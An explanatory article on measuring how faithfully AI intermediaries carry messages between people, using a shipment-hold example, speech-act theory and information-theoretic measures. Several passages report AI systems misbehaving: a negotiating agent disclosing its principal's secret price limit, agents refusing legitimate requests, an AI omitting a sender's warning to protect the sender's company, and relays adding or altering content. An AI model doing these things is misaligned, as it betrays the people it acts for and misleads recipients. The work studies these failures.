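# Measuring information fidelity when an AI system carries a message between people

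## How AI systems come between a sender and a recipient

An AI intermediary is an AI system that elicits, writes, changes, stores, summarises or answers questions about one person's message to another, such as an email assistant that drafts a reply or a chatbot that takes questions for an absent colleague. The sender is the person whose message it is, and the recipient is the person meant to understand it. The intended message is what the sender wants the recipient to understand, and information fidelity is how closely what reaches the recipient matches it. The intended message may differ from the sender's words, since people misspeak and leave things out. Scholars also disagree about what an intent is. Fidelity also depends on the recipient's purpose. A summary with the right delivery date may be enough for a warehouse clerk but useless to the engineer who has to find out why the product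 broke.

More people now put an AI system between themselves and their readers. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025. The share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17% over the same period.

### AI-mediated communication

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) apply that term to cases where a computational agent acts for one of the people communicating, "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages to accomplish communication or interpersonal goals". Their definition includes a bot that a political candidate uses to talk to thousands of voters. It excludes asking Siri for the weather, because Siri represents nobody. It also excludes news feeds and email filters, which affect what people see but support communication only indirectly.

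Hancock and colleagues described such systems along five dimensions: how much the AI changes, the medium it works in, the goal it optimises for, how far it acts without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. Their examples of goals include appearing attractive, trustworthy, humorous or dominant, and the definition does not require the message to arrive intact. A tool that makes a hesitant sender sound certain may do what its designers wanted and still alter the message. Supervision affects who can catch the change. With smart replies, the short ready-made answers that Gmail offers, the sender picks one and can edit it before sending. The sender has no such check when an AI holds a whole conversation on their behalf.

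In 2020, most of these tools helped senders, and Hancock and colleagues expected receivers to adopt them later. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, have made that happen. In January 2026, Google expanded the writing and summarising tools in Gmail (Fortune, 2026). Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes a feature that polishes an email or drafts one from scratch, and another that condenses a thread with dozens of replies into its key points. Paying subscribers can also ask questions about their inbox, such as which plumber quoted for the bathroom last year. The same company's AI can therefore write an email for the sender and summarise it for the recipient.

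Definitions of AI-mediated communication have broadened as the products have changed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) credits the 2020 article but defines the term more broadly, as any interaction where AI takes part in producing or transforming human messages. The AI no longer has to act on anyone's behalf, so the definition fits a summary that an email service shows without the sender or recipient asking for it.

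### Four arrangements

When an AI writes or edits for the sender, the sender can usually read the result before it goes out. Most writing requests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, concern text that users have supplied themselves, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Those senders can compare the new version with their draft. Drafting from scratch is riskier because the AI adds more text of its own. For example, someone who types "tell Dana I can't make it" might get back four polite sentences that include an excuse they never gave.

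When an AI summarises a message for the recipient, the sender doesn't see the summary and may not know that one exists. Only the recipient can correct it, by opening the original, which people use summaries to avoid doing. Using AI to summarise messages for recipients is at least as common as using it to write them for senders. In YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), from an April survey of 1,082 US citizens, 30% of respondents had used AI to summarise text and 20% had used it to write someone an email.

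An AI system can also write for the sender and then read for the recipient. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, criticize a "communication theater" in which senders have language models expand a few bullet points into long prose, and recipients have language models condense it back into bullet points. Theirs is a position paper, and its account of common practice is more an argument than a measurement. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, model the same arrangement as a pipeline in which one model call writes for the sender and another reads for the recipient. Perhaps neither person reads the long text carefully, and if the summary is wrong, each can blame the other's tool.

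In the remaining arrangement, the AI interviews the sender and later answers the recipient's questions. Rafi and colleagues propose a system called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator") that is meant to work this way. This arrangement doesn't require a letter or email. Each recipient gets answers only to the questions they ask, so two recipients may learn different parts of the message.

Several products already answer questions on a person's behalf, though they learn about the person from documents instead of an interview. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, which turns a job seeker's résumé, work samples and other files into a "digital twin" that recruiters can question. Its founder, Ashutosh Garg, expects recruiters to send their own AI agents to question the twins, which would put AI at both ends again. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin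 company Circle, trained an agent on podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026). Harvard Business School has AI versions of its professors that advise students on start-up ideas, drawing on the school's wider research as well as the professor's own expertise. A student who gets sound advice from one of them can't easily tell whether the professor would have given it. Doubles like these are also less constrained than a system that carries a message, since the person may never have considered the question.

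### One message through three stages

Suppose a test engineer wants a shipping manager to know the following: "Three of 40 units failed. I suspect the seal, but I'm not sure. Please hold the shipment until Thursday unless the client objects." The message is short, but it has seven content units, meaning pieces that someone can check separately:

1. There were 40 units.
2. Three of them failed.
3. The seal is the suspected cause.
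4. The engineer is unsure about the cause.
5. The manager should hold the shipment.
6. The hold lasts until Thursday.
7. The hold does not apply if the client objects.

Some of these depend on others. The doubt makes no sense without the seal, and the exception makes none without the hold.

Capture is the stage where the AI gets the message from the sender. In an interview, the AI asks the engineer what happened and keeps a transcript. It might ask about the failures, the cause and the action needed, then end the conversation before the engineer mentions the client. The transcript would then lack the exception, and later stages could restore it only by guessing. Leading questions can also make the engineer sound too certain. If the AI asks "So the seal failed?", the engineer may well reply "probably", which is a firmer claim than they would have volunteered.

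Representation is the stage that turns the message into a stored form, such as notes or a structured record. A record might have fields for the number of units, the number of failures, the cause, the action and the date. If it has no field for confidence, "I suspect the seal, but I'm not sure" is stored as "cause: seal", which presents the engineer's hunch as a finding. "Thursday" is clear on the day of the interview, but if the record stores the word without a date, someone reading it a week later will take it to mean the wrong day. An engineer who reads the record before anyone queries it could catch both errors, and Rafi and colleagues include such a review in their design.

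At retrieval, the AI finds stored content and uses it to answer the recipient. The manager asks, "Can I ship on Wednesday?" The AI finds the hold and answers "No, wait until Thursday", leaving out the exception even though the record contains it. If the manager asks whether the client has agreed to the delay, the faithful answer is that the engineer didn't mention it, and a "yes" would be made up.

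Question-answering also creates a problem that a letter doesn't, because the recipient may not ask about the most important part of the message. Suppose the manager asks only how many units failed. The AI correctly answers "three of 40," and the manager, who has no reason to ask anything else, ships the goods. The answer is complete as a response to the question, but it omits the part of the message the engineer most needed the manager to hear. Before scoring, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the answer against the question or against the intended message.

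The stages are less distinct in the other arrangements. An AI that polishes the engineer's draft captures the message when it receives the draft, and it may store nothing beyond the conversation. A summarising tool starts from the finished email, so anything the engineer forgot to write down was lost before the AI became involved.

### Basic tools for scoring

To score the AI's output, an evaluator compares it with a reference, which is a text, record or answer. The reference stands in for the intended message because nobody can inspect that message directly. For the shipment message, the list of seven units can serve as the reference.

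Suppose the manager receives this summary: "Three of 40 units failed because of a faulty seal. Hold the shipment until Thursday and notify the client." It has six content units. Recall is the share of the reference's units that appear in the output. Five of the seven do (the 40, the three failures, the seal, the hold and Thursday), so recall is 5/7, or 71%. Precision is the share of the output's units that the reference supports, here 5/6, or 83%. The two missing units, the doubt and the exception, are omissions. The instruction to notify the client is an addition because the AI introduced it.

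That count gives full credit for the seal, although the engineer only suspected it and the summary gives it as fact. A stricter evaluator would call this an alteration, a unit kept but changed in meaning, and give no credit for it. Recall then falls to 4/7 (57%) and precision to 4/6 (67%). The scores also depend on how the evaluator divides the message. Someone who treats "three of 40" as a single unit has six units in the reference, and recall under the lenient count becomes 4/6 (67%) instead of 71%. Percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both divided and matched the units in the same way. Plain recall also gives every unit equal weight, so losing the number 40 lowers the score as much as losing the request to hold the shipment. An evaluator can weight the units, but then has to justify the weights.

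Embedding similarity avoids counting altogether. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The method takes little compute, and it can score "don't ship before Thursday" as close to "hold the shipment until Thursday" although the wording differs. But it can also give a high score to messages that share a topic and differ in meaning. "Hold it unless the client objects" and "hold it if the client objects" share nearly every word but give the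 manager opposite instructions about an objecting client. The score also doesn't show which unit went missing.

A model judge is a language model that scores another system's output. An evaluator gives it the reference, the output and instructions, for example to mark each of the seven units as present, missing or altered, or to grade the whole text from one to five. The judge can in principle detect that "unless" has become "if". It can also make the same kinds of mistake as the system it is grading, so evaluators need to check its marks against human marks.

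All of these tools can score one stage or the whole journey. A stage score compares what goes into a stage with what comes out. An end-to-end score compares the intended message, or the reference standing in for it, with what the recipient receives. Suppose the interview loses the exception, the record loses the doubt, and the manager then asks for the whole message and gets everything that is left. Recall is 6/7 at capture, 5/6 at representation and 5/5 at retrieval. Their product, 5/7, is the end-to-end recall. The manager is misinformed even though retrieval was perfect, so a good score at one stage is weak evidence about the message. The end-to-end score reveals the loss but doesn't show where it happened.

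The multiplication works only if the stages lose information and never add any. If the answering model happens to guess the missing words "unless the client objects" correctly, because notes of this kind often end that way, end-to-end recall rises to 6/7. A stage score would count the same words as an addition, because nothing in the stored record supports them.

End-to-end scores often cover a single aspect of a message. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure stance, the position a person takes towards a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax". They give a model the proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and have it write an argument. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first call's context, reads the argument and picks one of the five stances. The score is the average probability that this stance matches the original.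 The reference is unusually clear because the experimenters choose it. But the sender supplies only a position and the model provides all the reasons, so an argument can earn a perfect score even if the sender would reject the reasons it gives.

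## What it means to preserve a sender's intent

Philosophers of language distinguish four things that an AI intermediary might preserve: the sender's words, what the words say, what the sender means by them, and the act the sender performs in saying them. An output can keep one and lose another. An exact transcript of a sarcastic remark keeps every word, but a reader who can't hear the tone may take the remark as praise. A request can stay the same in translation even though all the words change.

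### Words, content, meaning and act

An evaluator can check word fidelity by comparing two strings of text, but checking content takes more judgement. Content is what a sentence literally says in its context, and sentences with different wording can have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "Mary saw John" and "John was seen by Mary". Preserving the content may even require changing the words, such as replacing the engineer's "Thursday" with a date.

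People often mean more than their words say. Someone on a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot" wants the other passenger to move. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers mean something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to help bring the effect about. He rejected a causal view, on which an utterance means whatever attitude tends to prompt it in speakers and result from it in listeners.

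These conditions exclude hidden aims. Someone who secretly leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene wants the police to suspect Smith but hasn't told them anything. Similarly, an engineer's private hope that the failures will embarrass the seal's supplier isn't part of the message to the manager. An AI that picked up this hope in an interview and passed it on would be adding to the message. Philosophers still dispute Grice's details. A mathematics teacher who proves a theorem, for example, wants students to believe it because of the proof, not because they recognise what the teacher intends. Some later accounts therefore focus on what speakers openly show about their commitments or state of mind. Grice's account and these later ones all require the sender to make a meaning open for it to count, and an evaluator can use that requirement.

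J. L. Austin and John Searle studied what people do by speaking, such as asking, commanding or asserting. Austin called this the force of an utterance. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content but different force. Wording often leaves the force unclear. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and an AI that summarises it has to choose one or keep the ambiguity. Force also varies in strength. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives the example of "Turn the music down", which becomes a request with "please" and only a hint when reworded as "The music is too loud". An AI that polishes a blunt email can weaken its force in the same way without changing its subject.

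Philosophers dispute the boundaries between these categories. According to *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024), Searle objected that Austin's act of saying something already carries a force, so it is not distinct from acts such as asserting, and many philosophers have followed him. Researchers can use the categories without settling the dispute. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of how models interpret questions in context, adopts a coarse version as a "practical abstraction". Its labels include directives, which cover requests and orders, and assertives, which cover reports and predictions.

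Language models can detect a sender's intent and still fail to act on it. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states could identify the sender's intent for all six models, even when the sender had not stated it. Yet three of the six responded to the literal content by default. A model may therefore detect a hint but still relay it as a bare fact.

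An evaluator has to choose which parts of a message the AI must keep. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to vary how politely AI players spoke in a game of hidden roles. The model rewrote each statement with instructions to preserve the addressee, the recommended action, the evidence and the speaker's certainty. A judge model, GPT Luna 5.6, then checked whether the action and its target were unchanged and whether the reasons were still there. The rewrites were meant to change the wording, so differences in wording were not errors.

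### Weaver's three problems

In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver divided communication into three problems. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols are transmitted. The semantic problem is how closely the receiver's interpretation matches the sender's intended meaning. The effectiveness problem is whether the received meaning leads the receiver to act as the sender wanted. Claude Shannon's formulas, which Weaver was explaining, measure information without regard to meaning and apply primarily to the technical problem.

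An engineer's email asking a manager to hold a shipment can arrive with every character intact and still mislead the manager about what to do. The manager can also understand the request perfectly and refuse it. In that case the message was conveyed faithfully, although the engineer didn't get what they wanted. Or the manager might hold the shipment because the truck broke down, without ever reading the message. An evaluator who scores only what the recipient does will count the refusal as a failure of the AI and the held shipment as a success. Tests of what the recipient does are still useful, but they need a check on why the recipient did it.

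Weaver suggested adding a source of "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram, to represent distortions of meaning that the sender doesn't intend. An AI that rewrites drafts fits that description. Weaver also thought a sender might adjust a message so that its meaning plus the noise gave the recipient the intended meaning. For example, an engineer who knows that the email assistant tones everything down might write "STOP the shipment". This works only while the assistant keeps editing in the same way. Weaver also expected errors to increase when a sender gives an audience more than it can take in. If so, padding does harm even if every added sentence is true, because the recipient takes in less of the rest.

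### When a difference becomes a misunderstanding

No relay matches the intended message in every respect, so an evaluator needs to know which differences matter. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between what a speaker wanted to convey and what the listener understood, provided it is large enough to be material. In symbols, a misunderstanding occurs when

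d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where M is the intended meaning, M̂ is the reconstructed one, d measures the distance between them, and τ is the materiality threshold. A difference crosses the threshold when it would lead the listener to act differently, commit to something different or draw a different conclusion from the one the speaker sought.

Suppose a relay leaves out the 40. A manager who would hold the shipment after three failures in any batch does the same thing either way. A quality engineer needs the number to work out the failure rate, so the omission is material for that reader. The threshold therefore depends on the recipient's purpose as well as the wording. It is also much harder to meet for actions than for conclusions, because almost any lost detail changes some conclusion. An evaluator therefore has to say in advance which conclusions count. Abbaschian's formula leaves the distance d unspecified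 and gives no score until someone supplies it.

Under this definition, a divergence counts whether or not anybody notices it. Abbaschian treats the chance of catching and correcting a divergence as a separate quantity, recoverability, and a small divergence can be harder to recover from than a large one because the conversation looks normal. In fog at Tenerife in 1977, a captain radioed that his aircraft was "now at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff run. The controller took this to mean that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The collision that followed killed 583 people.

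Drawing on nine fields, from linguistics to engineering, Abbaschian identifies eleven mechanisms. The examples here apply them to the shipment.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | The sender speaks before settling what to say | The engineer hasn't decided what a client's objection should change |
| Common-ground overestimation | Someone assumes knowledge that the other person lacks | The engineer never says which batch failed |
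| Perspective-taking failure | Someone knows the other's viewpoint but doesn't use it | The engineer gives a test number, knowing that the manager works from order numbers |
| Encoding ambiguity | The wording allows two readings and the listener picks the wrong one | "Until Thursday" might or might not include Thursday |
| Channel and medium distortion | The medium removes, delays or changes information | A summary cuts the last sentence |
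| Referential misalignment | Two people attach the same expression to different things | The manager holds a different shipment |
| Presupposition mismatch | The wording takes for granted something the listener doesn't share | "Keep holding it" reaches a manager who never started |
| Pragmatic inference failure | The listener misses or misreads an implied meaning | The manager takes "I wouldn't sign for that batch" as a remark about paperwork |
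| Illocutionary force mismatch | The listener mistakes the act | The manager reads a request as a report |
| Attributional distortion | The listener blames the sender's character or motives | A curt summary makes the engineer seem rude |
| Repair failure | Nobody checks or corrects the understanding | The manager has no way to ask what "it" meant |

Eight of these mechanisms usually create a divergence. Medium distortion and attributional distortion usually worsen one that already exists, and repair failure lets it persist. The list synthesises earlier research, and nobody has tested whether independent coders would assign the same mechanisms to the same conversations. Abbaschian alone coded the paper's nine illustrative cases, six of which are constructed or stylised.

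An AI that writes a message for the sender chooses the wording using assumptions about the recipient that the sender never sees. An AI that summarises a message removes cues and context that the recipient could have used to check an interpretation. An AI that relays messages between two people can also take away their chance to correct misunderstandings, since neither person sees both the original message and the delivered version. As Abbaschian acknowledges, these are inferences from research on people, not findings about deployed systems.

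The loss of repair is serious because conversation depends heavily on it. In a survey of twelve languages that Abbaschian cites, people stopped to fix a problem with speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. People also seem less willing to make such repairs with machines. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, participants started fewer repairs when they talked through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew a computer had generated the words.

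A better writing tool can therefore leave people worse informed. Suppose that 100 messages sent directly produce ten misunderstandings and people catch eight, leaving two. An AI relay carrying the same messages produces only six, but people catch two, leaving four. The relay would get a better fidelity score if evaluators looked only at the delivered text, so they also need to count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to ask questions. Designers can help people catch more of these errors by having the AI read the message back to the sender or show the recipient the original.

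### Scoring the shipment message unit by unit

Suppose the manager receives this relay of the engineer's message: "Three units failed because of a faulty seal; the shipment is on hold until Thursday." It is short and fluent, and every part of it resembles something the engineer said. In the lenient column below, a unit of information gets credit if its subject is preserved, while in the strict column its meaning must be preserved too.

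| Unit in the reference | What the relay does | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were 40 units | Omits it | 0 | 0 |
| Three of them failed | Keeps it | 1 | 1 |
| The seal is the suspected cause | Alters it: the seal is the cause | 1 | 0 |
| The engineer is unsure about the cause | Omits it | 0 | 0 |
| The manager should hold the shipment | Alters it: the shipment is already on hold | 1 | 0 |
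| The hold lasts until Thursday | Keeps it | 1 | 1 |
| The hold does not apply if the client objects | Omits it | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | | 4/7 (57%) | 2/7 (29%) |

The relay contains four units, so its precision is 4/4 under the lenient rule and 2/4 under the strict one. A relay can have perfect precision and still contain serious errors if the evaluator checks only whether each topic appears in the source.

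Without the 40, the manager can't tell how widespread the problem is, because "three units failed" could mean three out of three or three out of 4,000. Without the exception, the instruction is firmer than the one the engineer gave, and the manager has no reason to think the hold should end if the client objects.

Dropping the engineer's doubt turns a conjecture into an assertion. Someone who asserts that the seal failed should withdraw the claim if they can't say how they know, while someone who conjectures it needs a reason but doesn't claim to know. The relayed message makes the engineer answerable for an assertion they never made, and a manager who trusts it might order new seals before anyone has tested the old ones. In the table, this single change of wording counts as two errors, an altered cause and a missing doubt. An evaluator who treats the suspicion and the doubt as one unit would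 get a strict recall of 2/6 (33%).

Changing "please hold the shipment" to "the shipment is on hold" turns a request into a report, which is harder to see because the topic is the same. Philosophers explain the difference with two shopping lists. A husband uses his list to decide what to put in the cart, while a detective following him lists the same items by writing down what he buys. If the cart and the list disagree, the husband should change the cart, but the detective should change the list. A request works like the husband's list, and a report like the detective's. The engineer asked for a hord that nobody had arranged yet. The relay tells the manager that the hold exists, so the manager may do nothing and let the shipment leave on Wednesday.

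That reading also casts doubt on the credit for "until Thursday", because the date survives only as the end of a hold that nobody has started. An evaluator could choose to credit the date only if the request is also preserved, which would lower strict recall to 1/7 (14%).

With equal weights, a relay whose only fault is to omit the 40 and one whose only fault is to turn the request into a report get the same strict recall, 6/7 (86%), even though the errors differ in importance. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives pieces of private information a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm a leak would do, and an evaluator could weight content units in a similar way. For the manager, the request, the date and the exception might get 3 each, the unit for the three failures 2, and everything else 1, for a total of 14. The relay without the 40 then scores 13/14 (93%), and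 the one without the request scores 11/14 (79%). For a quality engineer, the four units about the failures and their cause might get 3 each and the rest 1. The relay without the 40 then scores lower, at 12/15 (80%), than the one without the request, at 14/15 (93%).

Even the weighted score of 79% looks respectable, although the message could let the goods leave. Averaging lets the units that survive offset the loss of the most important one. It is safer to name the critical units for each recipient beforehand and report any failure on them separately.

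### Hard cases

Courts have written rules for human interpreters, who face similar problems. The California Court Interpreters Program's *CIP Ethics Manual* (2024) has separate entries for additions, omissions, changes in meaning, register and ambiguities. Such rules are stricter than an email assistant needs, because a court has to judge the speaker as well as understand the message, but they help show which parts of the definition of fidelity need care.

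Suppose a customer writes, "This is the third wrong part you've sent me. Refund me by Friday or I'm cancelling my account." An AI turns this into "I seem to have received the wrong part again and would appreciate a refund when convenient." Under the Indiana Courts' interpreter rules, an interpreter may not "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements", but a customer may ask an AI to do this. If this customer asked for a calmer email, they no longer want the company to understand their anger, so removing it doesn't reduce fidelity. Removing the deadline and the threat to cancel does reduce it, because a request for politeness doesn't withdraw them. If the company's own software softened the message without asking the customer, removing the anger would be an alteration too.

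A slip of the tongue can make a sender's words differ from the intended message. Suppose an engineer giving an AI a message for a manager explains that the replacement seals arrive on Thursday, then says "hold it until Tuesday." *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310* treats literal renderings as wrong when they distort meaning, but still requires interpreters to render apparent misstatements. An AI intermediary aims to convey what the sender wants the recipient to understand, so if the engineer meant Thursday, "Thursday" is the faithful output. The AI can't be certain of that, so it should ask while the engineer is still there. If the engineer has gone, it can give the manager both days and explain the conflict. An evaluator who uses the transcript of the engineer's words as the reference will mark a correct change to "Thursday" as an error.

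An AI relaying a message should treat inferences differently depending on where they come from. If the engineer reports that three of 40 units failed, the AI can say that 7.5% failed without adding anything the engineer would dispute. Other unstated meanings are part of the message because the sender intended them. When someone answers an invitation with "I've got a class at noon", a relay that reports only the class leaves out the refusal. But "the other 37 units are safe to ship" is a guess, even if it sounds reasonable, because a unit can pass one test and still have a weak seal. The AI may offer that guess as its own inference, but presenting it as the engineer's view would add something to the message.

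To decide whether an inference is part of a message, it helps to ask whether the sender meant the recipient to draw it and gave them a fair chance to recognize that intention. A sender can reveal a wish without meaning to communicate it. A friend who asks whether you intend to quit smoking probably hopes you will, but hasn't necessarily suggested it, so an AI that reports "your friend suggests you quit" may be overstating what your friend meant.

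Some senders don't yet have a complete message when the AI starts asking questions. In one of Abbaschian's constructed cases, a manager asks a colleague to "look into" an account, rejects the resulting risk analysis, and asks instead for a call to the client and then for a short summary. No wording of the original request would have been right, because the manager hadn't decided what to ask for. Senders can also form part of their message during the interview. When the AI asks what should happen if the client objects, the engineer may think about it for the first time and say, "Then I suppose you should ship."

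If the engineer stands by the exception, it is now part of the intended message. An evaluator using a reference written before the interview would count it as an addition by the AI. With a reference written afterwards, the evaluator would give the AI full marks even if a leading question had planted the idea. An evaluator can reduce the problem by recording the sender's message before and after the interview and asking the sender to explain each change. The evaluator also needs to record when each change was made, because if the sender withdraws a claim or request on Tuesday, a system that still gives out Monday's version on Wednesday is conveying something the sender no longer wants to say.

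### Every reference is a stand-in

These cases all depend on what the sender meant, which an evaluator can only infer from evidence. Abbaschian lists several sources of evidence, including later corrections and actions, the structure of the task, and the participants' accounts. Each is biased in its own way when used as a reference.

A transcript records the sender's slips and leaves out what they implied. A list of points that the sender writes separately avoids some of these problems, but people overestimate how much of their meaning is obvious to others. In a 1990 study, people who tapped out familiar tunes greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. A sender may leave the most obvious point off the list, so the AI gets no credit for conveying it.

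Asking the sender to approve the AI's version is more direct, but the sender already knows what the text is supposed to mean and may not notice that a stranger would read it differently. Weaver saw a related problem with asking the recipient. If one person asks "Do you now understand me?" and the other says "Certainly, I do", the answer proves little, because the listener may have misunderstood the question. He thought explanations could make this problem tolerable but never remove it. A more demanding test is to ask the recipient what they would do in a new situation, such as a call from an unhappy client, and have the sender judge the answer.

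Corrections in real conversations are good evidence that something went wrong, but they reveal only the misunderstandings that somebody noticed. If an evaluator relies on them alone, an AI that makes mistakes harder to notice will look better. To find the unnoticed ones, the evaluator needs a record of the exchange and an independent account of what the sender meant.

Experimenters can avoid much of this by assigning the message, as Liu, Bien and colleagues did in their stance tests. Such tests are precise about the assigned item but provide little evidence about senders who are vague, mistaken or still making up their minds. For real senders, two imperfect references with different biases are more informative than one. If an output scores 95% against the transcript and 70% against the sender's own list, researchers need to explain the gap, which the AI may not have caused.

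### Fidelity and loyalty

An AI intermediary may owe its sender loyalty as well as an accurate message. The translation scholar Christiane Nord (2007) calls loyalty a relationship between people who expect not to be betrayed, whereas fidelity usually refers to a similarity between texts. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an AI agent selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep that minimum secret. If the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price and the agent answers "$12,000," it accurately reports what the owner said but betrays the owner by revealing the secret.

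An agent that discloses its principal's limit in a negotiation can lose everything the principal stood to gain. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested negotiating agents against five duties from agency law, including loyalty and confidentiality. A careful rule-based agent won an average of 0.70 of the surplus available above its principal's limit. Adding one sentence that disclosed the limit reduced that average to 0.00. The scripted counterparty always exploited the information, and Liu notes that current AI counterparties behave less harshly.

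Withholding the minimum is not a failure of fidelity under the definition used here. The owner told the agent about the $12,000 but never wanted the buyer to know it, so the figure is part of the agent's instructions, not the intended message. An evaluator who used the whole conversation between owner and agent as the reference would wrongly score the figure's absence as an omission. The reference has to mark which facts the sender wants conveyed and which are for the agent alone. Agents can be too secretive, and Li and Shi also penalise those that refuse their principal's legitimate requests.

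Loyalty to the sender conflicts with fidelity to the message when the sender wants to say something against their own interest. Suppose an engineer wants to tell a client that a seal may be faulty, and the AI leaves this out because it could expose the engineer's company to a legal claim. The omission may protect the engineer, but the client doesn't get the warning the engineer meant to send.

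## Measuring loss with information theory

Counting content units gives an AI intermediary credit for lucky guesses. Suppose nine in ten of an engineer's hold requests include the exception "unless the client objects". An AI that adds those words to every request, without reading any of them, is right 90% of the time, but the manager can't tell from its output which requests have the exception. Measures from information theory give this AI no credit, because they track how much the output reduces the recipient's uncertainty about the message. Shannon (1948) developed these measures in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for telegraph and telephone engineering, which deals with Weaver's technical problem.

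### Entropy, equivocation and mutual information

Entropy is the recipient's uncertainty about a message before anything arrives. It is zero when only one message is possible, and it is highest when all the possible messages are equally likely. If the message X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A yes-or-no message has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. If "yes" comes 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the recipient could usually have guessed.

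Equivocation, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the recipient has the output Y. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the output has removed:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon used an example to explain why subtracting errors gives the wrong answer. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and 1% of them arrive wrong. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits a second, but the correct rate is 919, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty, the equivocation, is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. If the line is so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input, the mutual information is zero, and the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin. Subtracting errors would still give 500 bits a second, because half the digits would be right by chance.

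Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the original and the received version of a message and sends corrections. Over a long run of messages, the equivocation is the least information per digit the observer must send to fix almost every error.

### Losses along a chain of stages

Suppose an AI stores a message X as a record Y and then writes an answer Z using only that record. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the answer holds no more information about the message than the record does:

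I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The three must form a Markov chain, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the inequality by working out in two ways what Y and Z together reveal about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is zero, because the answer tells nothing new to someone who already has the record. The term I(X;Y|Z) is what the record would add for someone who has only the answer, and it can't be negative. I(X;Y) must therefore be at least as large as I(X;Z). For a message M that passes through a transcript T, a record R and an answer A, the same reasoning gives

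I(M;A) ≤ I(M;R) ≤ I(M;T) ≤ H(M)

A stage can discard material without losing relevant information. If the test results are independent and someone only wants to estimate how often the seals fail, "three of 40" is as useful as the full list of 40 results.

Xie's *Data-processing, Fano* gives a binary value corrupted twice as an example of a Markov chain. Adding numbers and a third stage turns it into a model of an AI intermediary. The manager asks "May I ship?", and the engineer's answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Capture, representation and retrieval each independently flip the answer 10% of the time. After two stages, the answer is wrong if exactly one of them flipped it, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. After three stages, it is wrong 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 24.4% of the time.

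| Stages completed | Answer correct | Equivocation (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| One | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two | 82% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Three | 75.6% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At the end, three-quarters of the answers are still correct, but four-fifths of the information is lost. The gap between right and wrong answers shrinks by the same factor at every stage, from 100 percentage points to 80, 64 and 51.2. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves this pattern for relays with equally reliable steps. A longer chain can help only if some step adds new evidence, for example by checking a claim or looking something up.

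Even a more capable answering model can't undo an earlier flip, because a record that reads "yes" looks the same whether the engineer said yes or said no and the interview recorded it wrongly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to language models and derives a ceiling on the information any model, however large, can provide from a given input.

Models sometimes restore missing words correctly, often because the rest of the text still contains the information. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, which is why a reader can repair many garbled letters from the letters around them. An AI can likewise restore a missing date if the record also mentions a retest "on Thursday, when the hold ends". It can also search the engineer's email or ask the engineer, but then its answer no longer depends on the record alone. Otherwise,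 like the AI that adds the exception to every request, it has to guess from prior knowledge of what engineers usually say, though the guess may be right.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so researchers have to run messages through real systems to measure how much information they lose. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) does this with a chain of models, each of which sees only the previous model's output and a fixed instruction.

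### Full information with no fidelity

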